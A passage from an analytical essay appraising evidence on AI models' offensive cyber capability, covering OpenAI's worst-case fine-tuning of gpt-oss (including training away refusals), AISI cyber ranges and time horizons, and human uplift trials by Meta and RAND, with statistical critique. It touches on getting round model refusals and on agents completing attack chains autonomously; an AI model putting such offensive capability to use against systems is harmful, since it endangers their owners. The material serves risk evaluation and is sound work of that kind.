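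The figure of 367 is rough. Wallace and colleagues describe the method as naive, and a caption in the paper links "hundreds" of attempts to a score of 50% rather than 75%. The exact number doesn't change the practical point that hundreds of attempts are feasible on a copy of open-source code but not on a monitored live system.

### Why the training added so little

Most of the improvement in the biology version came from removing refusals and from better use of the web. Neither helped with cybersecurity, because the original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests and browsing was of little use even after training. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

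Most of the failures came from wasting time on slow commands, ignoring hints and giving up on promising approaches, which had little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agent skills, so the researchers weren't surprised that a little more training on CTFs didn't fix these problems.

This diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on reading the model's attempts, and the paper gives no count of each kind of failure. The team could have tested it, for example, by giving the model software that interrupts slow commands and makes the model continue after it gives up. A sharp rise in the score would have shown that the model already had much of the necessary security skill.

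If the diagnosis is right, a later model with better general skills should do better at cyber tasks even if nobody trains it for them. The results of OpenAI's next models fit this prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5 fails four ranges with the same names as ranges in the gpt-oss study, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released three months later, passes all four. GPT-5 scored 27% on CTFs and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025).

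OpenAI attributes much of this improvement to the newer model's ability to handle long tasks. It was the company's first model trained to continue a task after filling its context window, and in the tests it could use up to ten windows. Results from Irregular, a security company, support this explanation. When Irregular tested the same model without making full use of this feature, the large lead over GPT-5 disappeared. The newer model solved 26 of 41 challenges, and GPT-5 solved 29. Irregular used different challenges, though, so the feature may not explain the whole difference.

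These results don't prove that general skill was enough. OpenAI says the model's training covered software engineering, mathematics, research, medicine "and more", so it may have included security tasks. The 76% also isn't comparable with gpt-oss's scores, because OpenAI revised its set of CTFs in July 2025 and a model now passes a range if one of 16 attempts succeeds.

The diagnosis also limits what the gpt-oss result can show about fine-tuning. Security training may add little to a model that keeps giving up early, since it rarely gets far enough to use what it learned. OpenAI fine-tuned only one generation of models, so its experiment can't show whether a model that works steadily for hours would gain more from the same training.

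### The contrast with the Princeton gain

Wei and colleagues reported a relative gain of more than 40%. OpenAI assumed a budget tens of thousands of times larger and found almost nothing. The two studies differ in nearly every respect:

| | Princeton | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder (November 2024) | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) |
| Material for fine-tuning | 33 of the model's own successes | 264 CTFs |
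| Final test | 36 high-school CTFs | Professional CTFs |
| Attempts counted in the original score | 1 | 12 |
| Reported gain | More than 40% relative, or at least 23 points | Slight; at most 4 points from the other methods |

The number of attempts explains much of the contrast. Most of the Princeton gain came from giving the agent ten attempts instead of one. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so the original gpt-oss already had the benefit of repeated attempts.

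Neither study shows that fine-tuning made its model a much better attacker. The Princeton paper's evidence on fine-tuning was contradictory, and OpenAI's gain was within the confidence intervals.

The units also exaggerate the contrast, since a gain of four percentage points would be a relative gain of 40% on a score of 10%, but only 8% on a score of 50%.

Some difference probably remains after these corrections. The Princeton team's redesigned workflow raised the score by about eight points on a single attempt, at least twice as much as any of OpenAI's additional methods. There are several possible reasons:

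- Qwen2.5 was an older and smaller model, so it may have had more to gain.
- gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which may have taught it most of what a better workflow or a few hundred CTFs could add.
- High-school exercises may be within reach of a slightly better agent, while professional ones require skills that neither team's changes supplied.

Zhuo and colleagues' results favour prior training as an explanation, because training Qwen3-32B to imitate larger models' successful attempts clearly improved it, while a similar method did not improve gpt-oss. But the models, training examples and tests also differed in this comparison.

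The published data cannot separate these three explanations, because no one has varied the model, its earlier training or the tasks while holding the rest fixed. Running gpt-oss and Qwen2.5 on the same exercises, with the same improvements and number of attempts, would at least separate the effect of the tasks from that of the models. Anyone with modest funds could do this, because both models' weights are public. Separating the effect of a model's size from that of its earlier training would be harder, because it requires models that differ in only one of the two.

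### How close the study came to a worst case

The title of the paper promises an estimate of "worst-case" risks. Its own list of limitations suggests that a determined attacker could do better.

In testing, the agent had a terminal and a browser, but no helper agents to divide up the work and no system for tracking long tasks. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which such additions improved results. Given their findings on time management and giving up early, these seem the most promising additions. The training data was also small and uneven, with plenty of cryptography exercises but no real examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The scores are best read as a lower bound on what an attacker with a million dollars could have achieved with gpt-oss in 2025.

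The researchers also acknowledge that they did not fine-tune any of the competing models. They expect that most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, so a model that still beat it was probably more capable. This reasoning works for o3, but it doesn't show how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download, which is the most important question for an open release. The team compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models in biology, but only with o3 in cybersecurity. Because OpenAI runs o3 on its own servers and monitors its use, a weaker model without supervision could still be the better choice for an attacker.

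Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. For cybersecurity, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that gpt-oss was a poor autonomous attacker by the standards of August 2025. They also warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level even if no single release looks important.

### From "below High" to Critical in thirteen months

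According to the paper, every model OpenAI had evaluated fell well below the company's High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines this threshold and a higher one, Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

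A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

Both definitions describe autonomous capability more than uplift. The framework's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. The cyber thresholds include no such comparison, so a model can cross them without anyone measuring how much it helps a person.

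In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was still below High but expected a model to reach that threshold soon. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls this a precaution and says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. OpenAI had set pass marks for three tests: professional CTFs, real vulnerabilities in web applications, and cyber ranges. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it was High.

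GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 ranges, including all five with the same names as those in the gpt-oss study, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed eight. The two models did equally well on CTFs, and on the web vulnerabilities GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. If both models had three attempts at each of the 34 web challenges, that difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance.

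Outside testers saw even less change. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes GPT-5.3-Codex as "materially similar" to the two GPT-5.2 models and still weak at long-term planning. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI also concedes that its own ranges are less cluttered than real networks and mostly lack defenders who could interrupt an attack. The model failed on one range that did respond to alarms. The "High" label in February 2026 therefore shows only that OpenAI's tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of skill.

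The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is much more direct. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working exploits.

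Because these flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws made public between June and August 2026. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. The expert-led assessments that found operating system flaws also produced a working attack on a well-protected browser. These are OpenAI's findings about its own model, but a developer has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that delays its product and restricts who may use it.

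GPT-5.3-Codex received its High label six months after the gpt-oss paper, and Astra received its Critical label thirteen months after. The paper's finding about gpt-oss may well still be right, since the published weights haven't changed, but its statement about the general state of AI models was out of date within half a year. The researchers partly expected this, writing that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

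### How far open-weight models trail

A developer can restrict access to a High or Critical model on its own servers, but the restrictions lose much of their value once an equally capable open-weight model appears. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how long that takes. AISI compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models that had similar results, and found a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

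The lag depends on the type of task. AISI used 70 short tasks that test individual skills, with five attempts at each, and cyber ranges that require a long chain of steps.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The Last Ones, a 32-step range |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

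Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models in cybersecurity at the time, so DeepSeek V4-Pro must have trailed the best ones by more than seven months on this range, and the headline estimate is slightly too favourable to it. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also cannot tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks the security skill for the next step or the general ability to carry out a long plan. Wallace and colleagues had the same problem with gpt-oss.

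Lower prices may offset part of the lag. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts would help with tasks the model sometimes solves, but much less with a step it never gets past.

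AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full capabilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, it did not fine-tune them. The gpt-oss result suggests that training on CTFs might not have changed the results much, but it comes from one older model, and GLM-5.2 may respond differently.

If a lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, open-weight models of similar skill would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of projection because those two models made some of the largest advances it had measured. Open-weight developers had caught up with smaller advances and may need longer to match these.

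The newest evidence points to a considerable gap. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and it could not solve the hardest levels of ExploitBench. The difference in scores doesn't translate directly into months of lag, which also depend on how fast the leading models have improved. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development, so anyone who can run the model can use whatever skill it has.

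## Human trials with 2024 and 2025 models, and RAND's re-test in 2026

OpenAI and AISI tested open-weight models working alone, so their results don't measure uplift. Meta ran a trial with human participants in 2024 for the release of Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, reports the trial briefly, and Wan and colleagues describe it in detail.

### Meta's trial with 62 employees

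The participants were 62 volunteers from Meta's staff. Half had experience in offensive security. The other half, whom the researchers called novices, had technical backgrounds but no such experience. Each participant spent an hour attacking a practice machine with only a search engine, then an hour attacking a second machine with a search engine and Llama 3. The model had no safeguards. It ran in a chat window with no connection to the exercise, so participants had to copy text back and forth.

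Wan and colleagues divided each attack into four phases: finding out what was running on the machine, identifying a weakness, getting in, and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer corrected their reports using records of the commands they typed.

| Effect of adding Llama 3 | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed | 39 instead of 32 (22% more) | 6% fewer |
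| Average time saved per phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Said they learned faster with the model | 22 of 31 | 17 of 31 |

(The time savings cover only people who completed the same phase in both hours.)

The 31 novices could have completed 124 phases in each hour, and the share they completed rose from 26% to 31%. No novice gained full control of a machine, with or without the model. A p-value of 0.34 means that a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time if the model had no effect.

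Wan and colleagues conclude that any benefit for novices was "marginal and inconsistent", but their data are also compatible with a larger benefit. A p-value of 0.34 puts the estimate about 0.95 standard errors from zero. The natural logarithm of 39/32 is 0.20, so the standard error is about 0.21, and the 95% interval runs from 19% fewer phases with the model to 83% more. This conversion is rough because the researchers' test compared how quickly people finished phases as well as how many they finished. Still, the wide interval fits their warning that the trial could detect only large effects.

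Participants' opinions of the model were a poor guide to their results. Novices reported a significant reduction in mental effort, and most thought the model had helped them learn. But the people who saved the most time were hardly more positive about the model than the others, with correlations below 0.2. This is another reason to be cautious about informal red-teaming.

### Why the order of the two hours matters

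Wan and colleagues randomised which machine each participant attacked first, so a difference in difficulty between the machines can't explain the result. But everyone worked without the model first and with it second.

The trial measured only the combined effect of using Llama 3 and doing a second session. Practice would raise second-session results, since participants had a break of only five to ten minutes and could reuse what they had learned an hour earlier. Fatigue would lower them, and so would time pressure, because some sessions ran late and participants had meetings to attend. If practice alone accounted for the novices' gain of seven phases, Llama 3 contributed nothing, but if fatigue and time pressure reduced their results by seven phases, it contributed fourteen.

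A larger trial with the same design would not solve this, because every participant would still get the model second. The usual solution is a crossover, in which half of the participants start with the model. Their results with the model minus their results without it equal u − t, while the same difference for the other half is u + t, so the average of the two is u.

A crossover trial can understate the uplift, because people who start with the model may remember what it taught them when they later work without it. If this raises their scores without the model by c, the average measured uplift falls from u to u − c/2. Putting each person in only one condition avoids the problem but requires more participants.

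The trial also used easy machines, mostly rated in the lowest three of Hack The Box's ten difficulty categories, and gave people only an hour for each, so we can't tell whether the uplift would have been larger or smaller with harder targets and more time. Of the 85 employees scheduled to attend, 62 completed both stages.

### Reverse engineering with GPT-4o and its contemporaries

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) used a design close to a crossover to study reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers use it to find weaknesses, and defenders use it to analyse malware.

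The team recruited 24 self-described experts and 24 novices, and wrote two programs of similar difficulty. Each participant analysed both programs in random order, with AI help on one, chosen at random. Participants could use GPT-4o (the default), GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini Pro. They could read the program's code but not run it. Afterwards they explained in writing how to obtain a hidden string, and two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8.

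The main measure was the score divided by the minutes taken. Novices averaged 0.07 points per minute with AI and 0.04 without it, an increase of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates (p = 0.03). The experts' rate did not change significantly.

The size of the novices' gain is uncertain because Basque and colleagues give a different average for novices without AI, 0.06, elsewhere in the paper, where they compare them with experts. From that baseline, the gain would be only about 17%. The two averages may come from different calculations, but the headline figure depends heavily on which one is right.

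The measure also gives speed as much weight as understanding. A participant who scores 2 points in 20 minutes has a rate of 0.10 points per minute, while one who explains everything correctly in 100 minutes has a rate of 0.08, although an attacker would usually need the complete explanation.

The models were most useful for recognising standard components. When a function implemented a published algorithm, such as a common encryption method, the models named it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the participants. For other functions, the models were correct 57% of the time and the participants 65%, a difference that was not significant. Experienced analysts already recognise many standard algorithms, which would explain why novices gained more. Some experts also lost time to the models' false claims about vulnerabilities.

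This is better evidence of uplift than Meta's trial, because random assignment removed the effect of order. But it concerns one skill that attackers use, and the participants did not carry out an attack.

### RAND's randomised trial

AISI commissioned a larger trial that did cover whole attacks. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI for up to eight hours. The participants were novices and "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Those with AI used these models as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

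The exercises were three attack chains, in which each step depends on earlier ones. They covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. The uplift estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

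Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. They are also harder to interpret than the completion rates because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, their long times would count only in the AI group, and the ratios would understate the time AI saved.

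The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave beginners basic skills, motivation or both. Early help can have a large effect on the final result. As an invented example, suppose a chain has five steps, 60% of novices pass the first without AI, and 85% of those remaining pass each later step. About 31% finish. If AI raises the first-step success rate to 90% and changes nothing else, 47% finish, a gain of 16 points. A good tutorial might produce much of the same gain, so a control group given a beginner's course would be useful.

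Refusals reduced whatever uplift there was. Half of the participants with AI had a model decline a request, and 40% of those (a fifth of the AI group, or about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. Meta's participants had an unmoderated model, so its trial measured what Llama 3 could contribute without safeguards, whereas the RAND trial tested commercial products with their safeguards on. Someone who could get around the refusals, or who used an equally capable open-weight model, might have gained more.

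### How much uplift the trial could have missed

A trial's statistical power is its probability of finding a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two groups of n people each, with success rates p₁ and p₂, the smallest difference that a trial can detect with 80% power is roughly

p₂ − p₁ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

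The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

With 157 participants, there were about 78 people per group. Suppose that 30% of the control group finished the easiest chain. The formula then gives p₂ ≈ 0.515, so the trial could reliably detect only an uplift of 21 to 22 points or more. For subgroups the difference has to be larger still:

| People per group | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
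|---|---|
| 78 (all participants) | 21 to 22 points |
| 39 (half of them novices) | 30 points |
| 353 | 10 points |

(All rows assume a 30% success rate without AI.)

The 30% baseline and the equal split between novices and technical participants are assumptions. With a 10% baseline, the smallest difference the whole trial could detect would fall to about 17 points. The detectable difference would be larger if only some participants attempted each chain.

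Under the same assumptions, the 95% interval around the novices' 18-point gain runs from about −3 to +39 points. A trial of this size would miss a real uplift of 18 points among novices about six times in ten. The null result on the easiest chain is therefore compatible both with no uplift and with the model more than doubling the number of novices who succeed. To detect an uplift of 10 points, Aguirre and colleagues would have needed about 700 participants, more than four times as many as they had.

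The results on the harder chains are more informative about whether participants could finish a chain. If none of 78 people with AI had finished one, the 95% upper bound on their success rate would be below 4%. A few successes would raise the bound slightly. So the trial largely rules out that people like these could finish the harder chains within eight hours using 2025 chatbots, but it doesn't rule out that the chatbots helped them complete much of a chain.

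### Do novices gain the most?

All three trials found larger gains for less experienced people. Economists and others have seen similar "skill-levelling" effects of AI in other kinds of work, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest their result may be another example. But their numbers are weak evidence for it. The two groups' gains differ by 13 points, and with 39 people in each of the four cells, the 95% interval for that difference would extend about 30 points in either direction.

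A much larger dataset shows a similar pattern. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes a 72-hour competition on Hack The Box with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 human-only teams. About 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human team beat the best AI team.

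Teams chose for themselves whether to compete with AI, although the article calls this possibly the largest "controlled" dataset of its kind. People who set up an agent for a competition may be more skilled or more committed than people who register on a whim. That difference alone could produce much of the gap among the lowest-scoring teams, where many human-only teams solved nothing. The top 5% of AI teams is only six teams. Hack The Box, which sells security training, organised the competition and produced the analysis.

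Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, found a reason to expect the opposite pattern. They observed 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges. The study could not measure uplift because everyone had access to an AI assistant offering a range of commercial and open models. The researchers instead examined 2,299 chat messages to see how participants used the assistant.

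Many teams had intended to work alongside the assistant but ended up handing it entire challenges. Skilled users gave it more technical detail and got better answers. Less skilled users often wrote vague requests, then repeated them hoping for a different answer. However, a few people with little or no experience used the assistant to learn what they needed and solved challenges they could not have solved otherwise.

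These findings are compatible with larger gains for novices on average. Novices have more to gain from explanations of basic ideas, but they may be less able to get a model to solve a hard problem. Which effect is larger would depend on the task and on how much direction the model needs. The user's skill matters less when a model needs hardly any direction, and the newer systems need less than the chatbots in the trials did.

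Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same challenges without human help. They tried four agent designs, each with three Claude models. The best of the 12 combinations scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for $96.32 in model fees, enough for second place among the human teams. The researchers conclude that poor prompting and missing context often limited the human participants more than the models' reasoning ability did.

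The comparison gives some support to that conclusion, but it would be stronger if the participants and the agents had used the same model, because some of the agents' advantage could come from a better model. Choosing the best of 12 combinations after the event also slightly overstates the agents' performance. Even so, the result suggests that many of these teams would have scored higher by letting an agent do everything.

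### The re-test and its three changes

In June 2026, four weeks after the trial's publication, RAND released a second study in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the same challenges. The models worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting a model run commands on a computer.

The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total fees. The researchers gave simple instructions with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when processes stopped responding. Some of these were challenges that nearly everyone in the trial had failed, including technical participants with a chatbot and eight hours.

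RAND concludes that attacks which were out of reach for non-experts in 2025 are now available to anyone who can install Claude Code. Before accepting that, it helps to see what changed between the two studies:

| | Person with a chatbot | Novice in charge of an agent | Agent with minimal supervision by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2025 | The trial: almost nobody finished the harder chains | Not tested | Not tested |
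| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Not tested | Not tested | The re-test: every challenge solved |

RAND compared opposite corners of this table. The models in the later study were more capable, and they worked as agents, while the earlier chatbots had depended on people to carry out their advice. The later study also had no human participants, who could misunderstand advice, lose patience or give up. Any of these changes could have had a large effect, and the two studies can't show how large each effect was.

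Other tests suggest that the newer models mattered. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both available in the trial, failed at least some of the company's cyber ranges when they worked alone with tools, so tools might not have been enough for the models in the trial. But OpenAI's ranges were different exercises, and Project Naptime had shown that tools can help a lot on some tasks.

Running Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest Claude model in the trial, through Claude Code on the same challenges would fill one of the empty cells and separate the effect of the newer models from that of the other two changes. This should be easy and affordable for as long as Anthropic offers the older model, since the entire re-test cost less than $20.

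The middle column matters most for uplift, because RAND did not test any novices with Claude Code. Its researchers knew each challenge had a solution, could tell when a process was stuck, and would recognise success. A beginner might install the software incorrectly, describe the goal poorly or stop too early. RAND acknowledges that installation will intimidate some non-technical people, but expects this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can explain the steps.

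RAND's inference about novices is still fairly convincing. The agents needed so little direction that a beginner would have little to get wrong. Because almost nobody finished the harder chains without AI, even an unreliable agent would provide a large uplift. If half of all novices could get Claude Code to finish a harder chain, the uplift would be close to 50 percentage points.

An effect that large would also be easy to detect. If half of the novices succeeded with Claude Code and none succeeded without AI, a trial with 12 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of a significant result using Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The original trial needed hundreds more people than it had because the expected effect was modest.

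Whatever caused the change, the older conclusion no longer applies to the tools now available. The trial may have measured the uplift from 2025 chatbots as well as its size allowed, but by the time RAND published it, an attacker could rent a much better tool for a few dollars.

### Earlier break-ins and missing defenders

During the re-test, one model saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had already made on the same target. RAND warns that if a company only partly repairs a system after an attack, another attacker's agent may find what the first attack left behind and continue from there, faster and more cheaply than tests on untouched systems would suggest. It would also be harder to work out who was responsible for which part of the attack.

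The incident also affects the measurements, because a model that starts from another's progress has not solved the whole challenge, and its recorded time and cost are too low. This probably matters little to RAND's conclusion, since the first model had to make that progress on its own. But the incident shows why testers need to reset their targets after every attempt. Meta did this in 2024, when it shut down the practice machines and wiped the participants' workspaces between sessions.

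No one defended the targets in either RAND study, so failed attempts had no consequences. The cyber ranges that AISI uses to test models without human participants also lack active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alarms. RAND adds that AI may also be helping defenders, which tests of attackers alone cannot measure.

RAND nevertheless considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". This assumption goes somewhat beyond what the re-test showed. It is most plausible for small organisations that install updates late and have nobody watching their networks, because their systems resemble the passive targets in the exercises. The re-test provides little evidence about well-monitored companies.

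Records of real misuse may include defended targets, but they have no control group. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these users, 67% used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share of users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

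Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous. It could also mean that more dangerous people started using Claude, or that Anthropic got better at catching them. The 832 accounts include only those the company had enough detail about, so they may over-represent elaborate attacks.

Two of Anthropic's findings are relevant to the trials. First, the least skilled users employed about 16 different attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The small gap suggests that AI supplied some of the expertise, though the counts don't show whether the techniques succeeded. Second, users' risk ratings did not correlate with whether they worked through a chat window, Claude Code or their own software. That seems to conflict with the idea that the move from chatbots to agents made a large difference. However, Anthropic compared only people it had already caught,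 and each of them had chosen which tool to use. An experienced attacker who asked a chatbot one difficult question could receive the same rating as a beginner who left the whole job to an agent.

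## The same cyber tasks run on successive models by the UK AI Security Institute

RAND's re-test couldn't show how much the newer models mattered, because the tools and the people also changed. AISI gives successive models the same tasks in the same test set-up, which is the most direct way to measure the gap between model generations. If the tasks, tools, token budget and scoring all stay fixed, a difference in scores that is too large to be chance must come from the models.

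The method still has weaknesses. A fixed set-up may suit one model better than another, and a task that every model fails, or every model passes, doesn't reveal any difference between them. AISI has encountered both problems. Its tests also measure autonomous capability rather than uplift.

### Two cyber ranges, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview

In a study published in March 2026, Folkerts and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. The Last Ones involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The team built both ranges, so models were less likely to have seen their solutions in training than those of public CTFs.

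With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. AISI also ran Opus 4.6 with a larger budget, and added Claude Mythos Preview in April:

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Average steps, out of 32 | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 0 of 10 |
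| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

At equal token budgets, Opus 4.6 completed about 8 more steps than GPT-4o. Comparing GPT-4o's result with Opus 4.6's best average gives a gap of 14 steps, but 6 of those come from the larger budget. Mythos Preview completed 6 more steps than Opus 4.6 at the same budget, so two months of progress in models added about as much as using ten times the tokens.

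The average number of steps completed can be a misleading measure of progress, because some steps take much longer than others. The best attempt in the March study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but Folkerts and colleagues estimated that those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range (43%).

The average also doesn't show how uneven Mythos Preview's attempts were. If three of the ten attempts completed all 32 steps and the average across all ten was 22, the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview's lead therefore came mostly from the three complete attempts.

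On Cooling Tower, the most recent models in the March study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps out of seven, and no attempt got beyond three. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range by May, which would have been hard to predict from these scores.

The newer version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the first version in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37 by Fisher's exact test), so Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so the advance wasn't limited to one developer.

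### Cyber time horizons

AISI also tracks how often models solve CTFs at each difficulty level. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025), success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. AISI reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Each of these percentages describes only one level of difficulty.

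A cyber time horizon combines the levels into one number, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. Length is measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI assigns this time to every task, runs the model on all of them and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of 16 minutes. This means it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's and the model gets 2.5 million tokens for each. The model may take more or less time.

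If the horizon doubles every d months, its length after t months is

H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/d).

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold.

Both estimates depend on the expert times, but AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. If every time were too long by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, because all models' horizons would shrink by that factor. An error that affected only the long tasks would change it, and AISI has the least evidence on those. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of them. Its estimates for The Last Ones show how uncertain such figures can be. The March study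 estimated that this cyber range takes 14 expert hours, and AISI's April report estimated 20.

The number of models is also small. AISI checked whether the trend depended on any one model by leaving each out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that no single model accounts for the past trend, but it can't show how later models will perform. The November estimate of 8 months was far outside that range.

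AISI calculates that METR's tests of software engineering, a broader skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. A peculiarity of AISI's own tasks is therefore less likely to have produced the fast trend.

### A failed extrapolation

Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes, the formula gives these predictions for a model released seven months later:

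| Doubling time | Predicted horizon at 80% reliability |
|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 29 minutes |
| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 45 minutes |
| 4.1 months (the fastest after leaving out one model) | 52 minutes |

Mythos Preview succeeded on every run of the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, within the same limit of 2.5 million tokens.

This calculation is an illustration based on one model, Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best at cyber tasks. AISI's forecast instead comes from a curve fitted to the best models at each date. A stronger starting model would have given a higher prediction. But to reach eight hours by April while doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon in September would have had to be about 2 hours 50 minutes, more than ten times Sonnet 4.5's. The choice of starting model therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole error. AISI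 also found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its fitted trend.

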